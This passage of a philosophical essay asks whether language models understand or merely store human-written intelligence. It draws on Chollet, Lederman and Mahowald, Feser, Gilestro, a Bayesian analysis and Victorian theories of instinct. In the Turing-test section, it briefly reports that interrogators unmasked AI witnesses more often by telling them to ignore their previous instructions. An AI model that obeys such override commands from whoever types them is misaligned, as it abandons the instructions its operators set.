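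The definition may also leave out part of what people mean by intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), which is partly a dialogue, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive notion. A retired geometer who can no longer learn anything new would score badly on Chollet's measure, but she might still understand geometry very well.

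In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) distinguishes application capacity, the ability to use existing knowledge on new cases, from acquisition capacity, the ability to get comparable knowledge from evidence. Wu imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same method for finding routes. Both can find a route that the mapmaker never thought of. Both then receive reports on all fifteen possible connections between the places in a different environment. One system makes a new map, while the other keeps using the old one. Questions about the old map could not have revealed this difference, however many were asked. Good performance can therefore fail to show whether a system could have acquired its knowledge for itself, but a system that couldn't have done so may still apply its knowledge intelligently.

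### Large models as cultural technologies

Chollet's argument applies to any machine, but Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans have one specifically about models that learn from human culture. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), they call discussion of these models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". They regard a large model as a technology that lets people use information other people have accumulated. *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay that builds on this work, compares such models with libraries and languages, and also with markets and bureaucracies. The market price of wheat, for example, can reflect what thousands of buyers and sellers know, but people don't take this to mean that the market understands wheat.

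Shalizi (2025) points out that ideas can pass from one mind to another only through something outside the mind, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. A cultural technology changes how this happens, as writing and printing did. He calls language models "a new form of information retrieval" and doesn't think they are much like minds.

Language models can produce sentences nobody has written before, so "retrieval" is a slightly misleading word for what they do. Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, explain how such sentences could make sense without the model understanding them. They gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, a question from a survey about experiences of the Covid pandemic. Its answer described feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. Readers can easily identify with this answer, although no survey participant wrote it. Durt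 and colleagues think that much of a word's meaning lies in how people use it, and that this use follows patterns. A system that models these patterns can rearrange them in ways that make new sense to a reader. If so, the model's fluency comes from the structure of human language use and is not evidence that the model resembles a person.

This view is a serious alternative to saying that the model understands. It explains the survey answer well, since almost anything plausible will do there, but it explains a research proof less well, because a text that merely sounds like a proof will nearly always contain a mistake. For a correct proof, the patterns the model learned would have to include which steps follow from which. A system that had learned those patterns and could use them on a new problem would be close to meeting some accounts of understanding.

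### A teapot instead of a compass

Gopnik had earlier tested, with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, what cultural technologies can't do. They distinguish passing on what other people say, whether or not it is true, from finding out what is true by acting on the world. Big Think's *Young children trounce large language models in a simple problem-solving task* illustrates their view with a world in which only birds fly. A language model asked to devise a flying machine in that world would never come up with an aeroplane.

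*Discovering New Functions in Everyday Tools by Children, Adults and LLM's* reports an experiment in which 42 children aged three to seven and 40 adults faced problems without the usual tool. In one, they had to draw a circle without a compass, and could choose a ruler, a stove or a teapot with a round bottom. Most chose the teapot, which they could trace around, rather than the ruler, which resembles a compass but doesn't help. The researchers also set an imitation task, where the right answer was the object that conventionally goes with the tool.

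They then gave written versions of the tasks to five language models. Newswise's *artificial intelligence systems excel at imitation but not innovation* reports that the models scored 59 to 83 per cent on the imitation task, similar to the human scores. On the innovation task, the models scored 8 to 75 per cent. In a report by the Association for Psychological Science, Yiu concluded that AI can help to transmit what people already know, "but it is not an innovator".

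These models included versions of GPT and FLAN from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what models can do in 2026. The spread of the scores is more informative. Guessing among three objects would give about 33 per cent. The worst model scored 8 per cent, so it must have favoured a wrong answer, plausibly the ruler, which people often mention alongside compasses. But the best model had also learned from human text, and it chose a suitable tool three times in four. Learning from human text therefore can't by itself explain the failures. The successes aren't conclusive either, since somebody may well have written about tracing a circle around a teapot.

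### The process and its traces

In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) make the broader claim that intelligence consists in the activity that produces finished work. A proof, for example, is only a trace of months of failed attempts, conversations and hunches. Language models learn from such traces, including published papers and working code. People seldom record the failures behind these, so Richardson and colleagues think that adding more finished work to the training data won't supply what is missing.

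They describe the process using seven features and judge how far different kinds of AI system have each one. Their judgements on coding agents, which write and test software over many steps, are typical.

| Feature | What it involves | Coding agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative trial and revision | Making many attempts and learning from the failures | Carry it out |
| Temporal extension | Coming back to the same material and building on earlier attempts | Only display it |
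| Engagement with uncertainty | Putting up with not knowing, and noticing when a problem is badly posed | Only display it |
| Feedback with the medium | Changing course when the proof, canvas or data resists | Carry it out |
| Value-laden framing | Deciding which problems are worth working on | Neither |
| Social and dialogical accountability | Having to answer other people's objections | Neither |
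| Formative dimension | Becoming a different practitioner through the work | Only display it |

A system "only displays" a feature if its output makes it seem to have the feature when it doesn't. For example, an agent that reads its notes from an earlier session may seem to have learned from that session. Richardson and colleagues say it has only looked something up, unless the earlier work changes how it approaches the next problem.

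Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called them strongly equivalent only if they also used the same step-by-step procedure on the same basic machinery. Richardson and colleagues think this standard is too strict for comparing a computer with a brain, so they rename it "hard" equivalence. For them, strong equivalence means having the same seven features, however each system produces them. They also find the same cycle of trial, resistance and revision outside human beings, in honeybee swarms choosing a nest site and even in slime moulds.

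Their main example of weak equivalence is Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained further on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices in tasks outside its training better than models that psychologists designed for those tasks. But other researchers removed the instructions or made them misleading, and found that Centaur's predictions often still fitted people's choices. A person who didn't know the task would have trouble choosing sensibly, so Centaur was apparently relying on other regularities. This is good evidence that a system can match human behaviour without doing what people do. It is weaker evidence about models that learn to solve problems, because Centaur's developers trained it to predict choices.

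Experts are a problem for the process view, because a chess master who sees the winning move at once shows hardly any trial and revision. The natural reply is that the master went through years of trial and revision beforehand. But if past practice counts, a model's reinforcement learning should count too, and Richardson and colleagues recognise part of the process in that training. They also accept that models which write out their reasoning actually try things out when a task is too hard to do without intermediate steps, as research mathematics presumably is. So "trained on traces" describes pretraining well but leaves out much of what happens afterwards.

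The remaining objection is that a model's own work normally stops changing it after release. This is true of most current systems, but it concerns how developers use models, not where the models' abilities came from.

### What people learn from finished work

People also learn from the products of other people's thought. A geometry textbook contains finished proofs and leaves out the failed ones, and a student who uses it learns most of her geometry from other people's work. If an ability learned this way belonged to the people who did that work, she wouldn't understand geometry either.

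Richardson and colleagues reply that nobody learns to prove theorems by reading proofs, and that students have to try, fail and revise. They cite a field experiment in secondary-school mathematics, in which students with unrestricted access to an AI tool solved more practice problems than other students. When the researchers took the tool away, these students scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. In later trials with 1,222 participants, people who had used an AI assistant for only 10 to 15 minutes then solved fewer problems without it.

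These studies mostly measure short-term effects, but they support the claim that seeing answers is a poor substitute for practice. They don't show that a student who has practised owes her ability any less to her teachers and books. A model trained with both pretraining and reinforcement learning has also done something like reading followed by exercises. As Wu says, using the product of someone else's thinking doesn't give the user all the producer's abilities, but it doesn't show that the user lacks abilities of its own either.

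A better way to distinguish models from students is by how much material they need. Someone who heard 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would hear about 1.4 billion words in twenty years. The training text of the small model SmolLM3 was several thousand times as long. This comparison counts every word, whereas Chollet's measure of experience counts only relevant and new information. It also ignores what the person sees and does and whatever was innate. Still, the difference is so large that models probably do learn less efficiently than people. But an inefficient learner can still come to understand a subject, so this doesn't show that the understanding belongs to someone else.

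### Libraries or librarians

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, test the cultural-technology account, which they call "bibliotechnism", on the narrower question of how a model's words come to mean anything. If a model is only a cultural technology, with no beliefs, desires or intentions, its words can have only derivative meaning, which comes from words that people wrote.

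A photocopier is a simple example of a machine that reproduces the products of human thought. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and so does the same word on a photocopy of the page. This would be true even if the page blew into a faulty copier that copied it by accident, because a chain of causes would still connect the copy to what the biographer wrote.

New sentences are harder to explain, but Lederman and Mahowald show that their meaning can be borrowed too. They imagine a program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has ever written it, but it is meaningful. Its words and structure come from human writing.

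A program that draws single words at random might print a sentence about Shakespeare's birth. Lederman and Mahowald think this would be a fluke with no meaning, like letters that the wind has blown into sand. The sense in a language model's output, by contrast, depends on the sense in its training text. If developers trained it on gibberish, it would produce gibberish. This argument seems to be the best defence of the view that models only pass on human thought, since it allows for models to produce completely new text.

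Their problem case is a name invented by GPT-4. They asked the model to choose a historical figure, make up a different name for that person and state true facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But probably nobody had ever called him that, so the name can't have borrowed its reference from earlier uses.

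In a stricter version, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then describes the picture using those names. No earlier text could have referred to those parts, because the picture didn't exist. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to manage this, but they didn't test it and only assumed success to see what would follow.

The simplest explanation of the first case is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This also predicts how it will answer further questions about her. According to interpretationism, a theory developed by philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. On this theory, the new name is evidence that the model has intentions, which would make it more like a librarian than a library.

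Defenders of bibliotechnism can look elsewhere for human intentions. One possible source is the people who rated the model's answers during training, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models trained without such ratings could also coin names. Another is the model's makers. A precise thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, and its reading still refers to that temperature because its makers meant it to. Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams might build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to calculate the probabilities of sentences. They find it odd that only the chatbot's words would mean anything. A defender could accept this result, which may be odd but isn't absurd.

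The intention might also be the user's, since whoever typed the request presumably wanted the new name to stand for the person described. But a random process could have produced the same request, and Lederman and Mahowald think the name would still have referred to Robespierre. They see more promise in the argument by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that words can have meaning because of how readers would understand them. The difficulty is that readers could understand letters in the sand equally well. A defender can also accept that the rest of the text has meaning but deny that the invented name does, which goes against appearances only for a few words.

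Some answer of this kind is probably good enough for "Marion Starlight". All the other words in the description have borrowed meanings, and together they identify Robespierre without the name. The picture is a better test, because the model makes both the names and the things they refer to.

Even if models pass the test, the conclusion is limited. Lederman and Mahowald point out that rabbits, and perhaps even fish, have beliefs and desires without being especially intelligent, and they leave open whether models understand language. Their argument also depends on interpretationism, which Block's machine challenges. The machine too would produce a name if asked to invent one, and attributing intentions to it would predict its replies very well. But somebody on Block's team would have thought of that name beforehand, whereas apparently nobody had thought of calling Robespierre "Marion Starlight"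 before GPT-4 did.

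## The view that performance is good evidence of understanding

When GPT-4 invented the name "Marion Starlight", the simplest explanation was that it meant Robespierre. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. People reason this way about each other all the time. If a student can answer questions that her teacher makes up on the spot about a proof, the teacher concludes that she understands the proof, because memorisation would explain her answers less well.

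Teachers judge whether students understand by how they perform, without examining their brains. People who trust performance as evidence of understanding think machines should be judged the same way, and that anyone who demands more evidence from a machine has to explain why.

### The case in *Nature*

Philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and linguist Leon Bergen argue that performance is good evidence of understanding in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a comment article in Nature. In passages that appear in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that people infer understanding in each other from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside each other's heads. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates, and they think the evidence for current models is already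 stronger than what people usually ask of one another.

They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. This requires breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. A pocket calculator lacks breadth. General intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either, and it doesn't require a system to work the way a brain does.

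Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes Chen and colleagues' three tiers of evidence. The lowest, the Turing-test level, consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people make. Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached the first two tiers.

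These tiers rank performances by how hard they are for people, not by how hard they would be for a system that stored human work. Most people find olympiad problems much harder than small talk, but past olympiad problems have published solutions. A model could therefore reach a higher tier without providing any better evidence that it isn't relying on stored work.

### Parrots, world models and slow learners

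Critics have called language models "stochastic parrots" since 2021. As Johnson puts it, the objection is that models only recombine patterns from their training text and so must fail on truly new problems. Success on such a problem is therefore evidence against the objection. ProofCouncil's answer to the First Proof problem about random noise looks like such a success, unless using a known lemma in a new way still counts as recombination.

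Readers disagreed about whether models can only interpolate, or fill in between cases they have already seen, in the comments on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the academic philosophy blog Leiter Reports. One thought so, but added that most of what people do is interpolation too, even in science. Another replied that the distinction between interpolating and going beyond the training examples is hard to apply to large models, because their inputs can vary in so many ways that almost any new input lies outside the range of those examples. Nearly everything a model does with new inputs would then count as going beyond them.

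Another objection is that models have no world model. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. By this standard, a system has a world model of tables and glasses if it can say what would happen to a full glass when somebody tilts the table. This standard may make the objection too easy to answer, because Block's string-searcher could give the right answer from its tape without representing tables or glasses. On Craik's account, the model has to be inside the system, so good answers to what-if questions are only evidence that the system has one.

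Chen and colleagues also discuss the objection that models need far more data than children do. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a level is as good a player as one who reached the same level in a year. This seems right about ability, but, as Chollet argued, how a system learned can still be evidence about what it learned. The philosopher Elisa Freschi, in a comment on Daily Nous, thinks the easiest explanation for the disparity is that a baby recognises a pattern while a model relies on the amount of data. Both chess masters presumably learned in much the same way, so the comparison doesn't address her suspicion that models learn differently from children.

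### A Turing test that the machine won

The best-known evidence for the lowest tier comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (not the Leon Bergen of the Nature article). They reported their main result in March 2025, and a journal published a longer version the next year, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for at most five minutes, then had to choose which was human.

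Some of the models had instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Others received some background information and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. The researchers included the 1960s program ELIZA to check that interrogators could recognise a weak opponent.

| Machine | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
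|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Interrogators correctly distinguished GPT-4.5 with its persona from a human only 27 per cent of the time, below the 70 per cent maximum that Turing had predicted.

A perfect imitation of a person would win half its games. GPT-4.5 won nearly three quarters, so interrogators must have been responding to something it displayed more than real people did, and this was probably not intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about things like opinions, feelings and humour in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When interrogators explained their choices, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style.

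Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. Telling the model to use slang presumably didn't change how much mathematics or English it understood, but the instruction doubled its score. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*, Benjamin Bergen says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and that the models won by making mistakes as a person would.

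Stored human writing could explain much of this success. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective at identifying the machine, and Jones and Bergen note that the training text contains a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Interrogators did better when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. The researchers can't tell whether these tricks helped or the people who used them were better at the game.

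A typical five-minute game had only eight messages, so the researchers ran another 396 games that lasted fifteen minutes and had a median of 22 messages. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Particle News' *Study finds GPT-4.5 can be mistaken for a human in short text chats* gives GPT-5's win rate as 59.3 per cent, so the original result doesn't seem to depend entirely on the time limit. But extra time helps only an interrogator who uses it to ask questions that a well-read impostor couldn't answer, such as Turing's questions about the sonnet.

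### Whether a known mechanism is explanation enough

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, the pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues treat both people and machines as black boxes and judge them by their outputs, when only the human mind is really a black box. Human intelligence is a natural phenomenon, and the concept of intelligence comes from it. Nobody fully knows how the mind produces behaviour, and no rival explanation of people's cognitive behaviour is available. But engineers designed language models and know that they work by statistically predicting tokens. Vannacci thinks this principle is enough to explain what models do without mentioning understanding. He accepts that artificial general intelligence is possible, but says that establishing it would require behaviour that the system's known mechanism can't fully explain.

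This condition seems impossible to meet. A computer's mechanism accounts for everything it does, and the same is presumably true of a brain. If neuroscientists fully explained how the brain produces a proof, it would be strange to conclude that mathematicians had never understood anything. Vannacci could reply that this conclusion doesn't apply to people because they are the standard cases of intelligence. But then a complete mechanical explanation doesn't rule out intelligence, so it can't rule it out for a model either.

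"It predicts tokens" also describes what training rewarded without explaining how the model predicts the next line of a proof that nobody has written. The model might do that by storing similar proofs or by working out what follows, and either would count as predicting tokens. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers have built very capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better argument for treating people and machines differently. In comments on Daily Nous, he accepts that people infer intelligence from behaviour but says they have to consider everything else they know as well. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant. But if the shopper knew that many people had been working hard to make imitation fruit, a glance wouldn't be enough. Similarly, it matters that an answer came from a person without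 a phone to consult. Maudlin thinks it would be a mistake to ignore this information, and that using it isn't prejudice.

He is right that the same answer can be stronger evidence when it comes from a person. But the shopper can still tell a real apple from a wax one by cutting it open or planting its seeds. Knowing that imitations exist is a reason to choose tests that imitations would fail. Maudlin goes further and says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the visible universe, as a complete lookup table would have to be. That assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

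### Feser's comparison with stage magic

The philosopher Edward Feser thinks this kind of evidence can't settle the matter. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), he distinguishes a thing's essence from the features that follow from it. Water is clear, and liquid at room temperature, because of its chemical composition. Heavy water has the same features but, according to Feser, a different essence. He says abilities in mathematics, language and science likewise follow from intelligence but are not what intelligence is. Its essence has to do with forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another. Defining intelligence by the tasks it makes possible is therefore like defining gold as a yellow metal, which would include pyrite.

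This criticism of the definition is fair, but it weakens the inference only slightly. A prospector who knows that colour isn't the essence of gold can still treat it as a reason to weigh the metal or test it with acid. People usually detect causes through their effects. If mathematical ability follows from intelligence, finding it in a machine is at least some evidence that the machine is intelligent.

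Feser therefore needs the further claim that computers use the wrong kind of method. Stage magicians such as Penn and Teller use sleight of hand and illusions, so even if real magic existed, their tricks wouldn't be examples of it, however good they were. He argues that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. The word "love" usually expresses the concept of love, so a program that keeps track of the word can give the impression of grasping the concept. Feser considers this a straightforward conceptual point about how computers work, not one of several hypotheses competing to explain the evidence.

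In an earlier blog post, quoted in Mind Matters (2019), he came close to the stored-intelligence view. He wrote that a computer made of Tinkertoys is a bunch of sticks moving around, and that the intelligence "is all in the designers and users".

The comparison with magic depends on knowing which methods could never produce the real thing. Everyone agrees that sleight of hand could never produce magic, but it is much less clear what a physical process would have to be like to grasp a meaning. Brain cells also respond to the physical properties of signals, and a commenter under Feser's post pointed out that people learn language from sounds and other people's behaviour. Feser defends his account of the human intellect at length elsewhere, and the comparison with magic will be more persuasive to people who already accept that account.

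He also counts only the programs' failures as evidence. Programs sometimes miss a nuance, and he says this shows that they don't understand. When developers fix the problem, he says they have only made the simulation more convincing. But if the point is purely conceptual, the failures are as irrelevant as the successes. Other commenters asked whether his view rules out any particular behaviour, so that a machine could someday prove him wrong.

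### The mimicry trap

In *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro turns that question into a general challenge. He thinks people fall into the trap when they start out convinced that a certain kind of being can't have some ability, see it behave in a way that would normally show the ability, and reinterpret the behaviour as imitation to keep their conviction. There may be good reasons to reinterpret a particular success, but it becomes a trap when someone would do the same with any success.

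One of Gilestro's examples is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in eighteenth-century Boston who wrote accomplished poetry as a teenager. Printers refused to believe the poems were hers, so in 1772 eighteen prominent men examined her and signed a statement that she had written them. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley" but "could not produce a poet". He did not say what she could have written to change his mind. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the reasoning, and that nothing in the debate about AI is comparable to the wrongs of slavery.

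Gilestro's modern examples vary in strength. In one, six language models judged the credibility of news sources and agreed with expert ratings 85 to 97 per cent of the time, while people without expertise did no better than chance. Edoardo Loru and colleagues still described the models as giving an illusion of knowledge, because they relied on associations between words. Gilestro regards this as a double standard, and "illusion" is a strange word for correct judgements. But storage is a plausible explanation here, because people have written a great deal about which news outlets to trust, and a model could do well by repeating their reputations.

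Gilestro proposes what he calls the concession test. Imagine that models go on improving as they have over the past five years, until they match or exceed human experts on new problems of many kinds. At what point would a sceptic concede that this was no longer mimicry? The sceptic's answer has to meet three conditions:

- It must describe a test that somebody could in principle run, so "genuine understanding" won't do.
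- It must apply equally to people and animals, so that a person who met the criterion would also get credit.
- The sceptic must fix it before the results arrive and promise to accept them.

Gilestro takes seriously the objections that a model's words have no connection to perception and action, and that benchmarks may reward fluency instead of intelligence. He asks only that people who raise such objections say what would change their minds, which many sceptics could do. He also accepts that how engineers built a system is evidence about it. But he suspects that many people would rate the same model more highly if it had arrived on an alien probe with no record of how it was built, and he thinks such records should matter less as other evidence accumulates.

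The test is less suitable for Feser. Nobody expects a mathematician to say what experiment would disprove a theorem, and if Feser's point is conceptual, failing the test doesn't show that he is wrong. But his argument then depends entirely on his premise that computers respond only to form. Gilestro makes this criticism of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who holds that intelligence requires engaging with meanings and that language models work only on the form of texts. Together these claims imply that language models aren't intelligent, whatever they do, so the second claim needs support that doesn't already assume this.

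It is also fair to ask Chen and colleagues what evidence would change their minds. They don't count false statements, slow learning or a lack of independent goals against general intelligence, and they give a reason for each. But if they could excuse any failure this way, they would be as closed to evidence as a critic who could dismiss any success.

### What a defender of the stored-intelligence view could concede

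One contributor to the discussion on Leiter Reports stated the stored-intelligence view as the claim that only the people whose products the software aggregates are intelligent, not the software itself. No prediction about what the software will be unable to do follows from this claim, so no result could count against it.

A defender can fix this by adding a prediction. If a system only stores and rearranges human work, it should do well where that work contains the answer or something close to it, and much worse elsewhere. The defender could then promise to give up the view for some branch of mathematics if a system, without access to outside papers, solved most of a set of new problems written after its training ended. Experts would also have to search the literature and find no proof that could be carried over with minor changes. Somebody could run this test, and a person who passed it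 would certainly get credit.

It is hard to decide what counts as "close". In the First Proof results, Schwartz's published proof was obviously close to the problem he set, while Lê's lemma was only a tool for solving another problem. A defender who attributes both successes to storage must say the same of human mathematicians, who constantly use other people's lemmas. Gilestro similarly accepts that checking whether a particular test leaked into the training data is ordinary good practice, but objects that dismissing every success because the data must have contained something relevant would disqualify anyone with an education.

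Another version of the view can't meet the challenge. Someone might hold that an ability belongs to the people whose work it came from, however well the system applies it to new problems. No performance could refute this, because it is a claim about who deserves credit for the ability, not about what the system can do. Its defenders need an argument for why the ability's origins should decide who deserves the credit.

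### How much a passed test should change someone's mind

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose a system either understands a subject ($U$) or only stores and rearranges what people have written about it ($S$). The probability that it understands, given that it has passed a test, is

$$P(U\mid \text{pass})=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid U)\,P(U)}{P(\text{pass}\mid U)\,P(U)+P(\text{pass}\mid S)\,P(S)}.$$

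All the numbers that follow are invented. Start with even odds, so that $P(U)=P(S)=0.5$. The first test is a published exam whose questions and answers have been online for years. An understanding system passes it with probability 0.9 and a storing system with probability 0.8. If the system passes, the probability that it understands becomes

$$\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.8\times0.5}\approx0.53.$$

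The second test consists of unseen problems with no close relatives in print. It is harder for everyone. An understanding system passes with probability 0.7 and a storing system with probability 0.05. Now a pass gives

$$\frac{0.7\times0.5}{0.7\times0.5+0.05\times0.5}\approx0.93.$$

The understanding system is more likely to pass the published exam than the unseen problems, but passing the exam is much weaker evidence of understanding, because the storing system would probably pass it too. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two systems' probabilities of passing, which is 1.125 for the published exam and 14 for the unseen problems. Even if published exams were independent of each other, it would take passes on 23 of them to equal one pass on the unseen problems. They probably aren't independent, since the same training text may contain the answers to all of them.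 Evidence does accumulate, as Chen and colleagues say, but many good exam results may together be only weak evidence of understanding.

People can also start with different probabilities. Someone who agrees with Maudlin might think there was only a 10 per cent chance that the system understood. The published exam would raise this to about 11 per cent, and the unseen problems would raise it to about 61 per cent. Someone who starts at zero will stay there whatever the results. The results also will not change anyone's mind if each one is equally likely under both hypotheses. Gilestro makes this complaint about a "real" understanding that makes no difference to anything a system does.

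If a system fails the unseen problems, the probability that it understands falls from 50 per cent to about 24 per cent. The probability stays above zero because a system that understands would still fail three times in ten.

A test may also be less new than it looks, as happened with several of the Erdős problems. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the problems had leaked into the training text, and that if they had, each system would do as well on them as on the published exam. The chance of passing becomes 0.74 for the understanding system and 0.20 for the storing one, so a pass now raises the probability that a system understands from 50 to only 79 per cent.

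How strongly a performance counts as evidence of understanding therefore depends on how well storage could have produced it. Five minutes of small talk in a persona is weak evidence, because a system with enough human conversation to draw on could probably manage it without understanding much. A correct proof of a new theorem is much stronger evidence, provided the system had no similar proof to copy. The 0.05 in the example matters most and is also the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on what was in the training text and how far a system could get by rearranging it.

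## The parallel argument about evolution and human minds

Even if a system solved every new problem, somebody might still say that the intelligence belonged to its makers. People said this about animals long before anyone built a machine that could answer questions. After Darwin, they could also say it about humans, with evolution in place of the maker.

### Aquinas on the hound and the clock

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas considered a hound that has followed a stag to a crossroads. It sniffs at two of the three roads, finds no scent and runs down the third without sniffing, as though it had worked out that the stag must have gone that way. In *Whether choice is to be found in irrational animals?*, Aquinas denies that the hound has worked anything out. He compares it to an arrow, which flies straight to the target as though it could steer, although the reason behind its course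 is the archer's, and to a clock, whose movements show the reason of its makers. Aquinas thought that God's art made natural things as human art makes clocks, so an animal's clever behaviour shows God's wisdom and not the animal's.

This is close to the stored-intelligence view. Aquinas says borrowed reason can be recognised in animals because those of the same kind invariably act in the same way. Uniformity isn't a very good sign of it, since people who can do long division also all get the same answer. Animals also vary more than he supposed. Romanes collected examples in *The Darwinian Theory of Instinct* (1884). A bird that had nested on a heated greenhouse stopped sitting on her eggs by day, when the building kept them warm enough, and came back at night when it cooled. Some bumble bees had a piece of comb that wobbled on a smooth table, so they took turns holding it steady with their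 legs for three days, until they had built wax pillars under it.

### Instinct as lapsed intelligence

Some Victorian writers agreed that an instinct may show more intelligence than the animal has, but they credited that intelligence to its ancestors. *Nature versus natural selection*, a book of the 1890s, sets out the philosopher George Henry Lewes's theory, in which an animal first solves a new problem by intelligence. The problem comes up every day, so the solution becomes a habit. The habit takes less and less attention, until the animal performs it unconsciously. Its offspring inherit the habit and can perform the act without having understood the problem.

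Romanes accepted this "lapsing of intelligence" as one source of instincts, alongside natural selection. His main evidence was animals' fear of humans. On islands where nobody had lived, birds landed on travellers' heads, and wolves took meat from a man's hand while he held a knife in the other. After the animals had some experience of people, their young were born afraid. Romanes thought this happened too fast for natural selection, because people had killed fewer than one animal in a hundred by the time the fear was hereditary. In his combined theory, intelligence starts an instinct and selection improves it once the intelligence has gone. *Nature versus natural selection* objects that this has the animal's intelligence play a part at one stage and not at the next.

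The novelist Samuel Butler went further and argued that instinct was literally memory. According to Allen (2023), in *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*, he began with a pianist who plays a four-part fugue while carrying on a conversation. Every note needs some attention, but the pianist has practised so much that she doesn't notice giving it. A newborn baby swallows and breathes with the same unconscious skill, so Butler concluded that the baby must have practised too, while it was still part of its ancestors. He thought every human being was a new edition of one original cell.

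If any of this were true, an instinct would literally be stored intelligence, because some ancestor would once have understood what its descendants do without thinking. Biologists gave up the theory mainly because they could find no way for a learned habit to pass into an egg. August Weismann argued that the cells that will become eggs or sperm separate from the rest of the body very early in development, so nothing the parent learns later can affect them. He allowed that the body might influence these cells slightly, and Butler relied heavily on this concession, but nobody found good evidence that animals inherit what their parents learned. Auguste Forel, an authority on ants, had believed that instincts were inherited habits but said that Weismann had convinced him otherwise. The historian Lilian Martins finds that Romanes followed Weismann on the use and disuse of organs but still explained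 some instincts by the inheritance of acquired characteristics.

Romanes had already seen that many instincts can't have begun as intelligent acts. He thought no animal had ever kept its eggs warm in order to hatch them. An animal that covers its eggs to protect them, as spiders do, also happens to warm them. As animals became warm-blooded, those that sat most closely on their eggs left the most young, and no animal ever had to know why this worked. Biologists now explain instincts in general this way.

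Lewes's theory fits a language model better than a bird. People solved problems by thinking and wrote down the solutions. A model trained on that text can produce similar solutions, perhaps without any of the thought that went into the originals. Animals have no bodily means of passing their discoveries into the next generation's instincts, but writing can pass human discoveries to a model.

### From a vending machine to a human being

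The best-known modern argument of this kind uses natural selection instead. The central suggestion of Dennett's essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" is that people are survival machines for their genes. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls his astonishment that philosophers dismissed or ignored it.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A road sign has derived intentionality, because it is about the town ahead only as long as people use it that way. An encyclopaedia also has derived intentionality. Dennett imagines putting the encyclopaedia into a computer that answers typed questions. On the usual view, the computer would still be a tool whose answers got their meaning from people, even though naive users might think somebody was talking to them. Philosophers such as John Searle, Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske think human thoughts have original intentionality,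 which doesn't depend on anyone else's purposes. Dennett argues against this in four steps.

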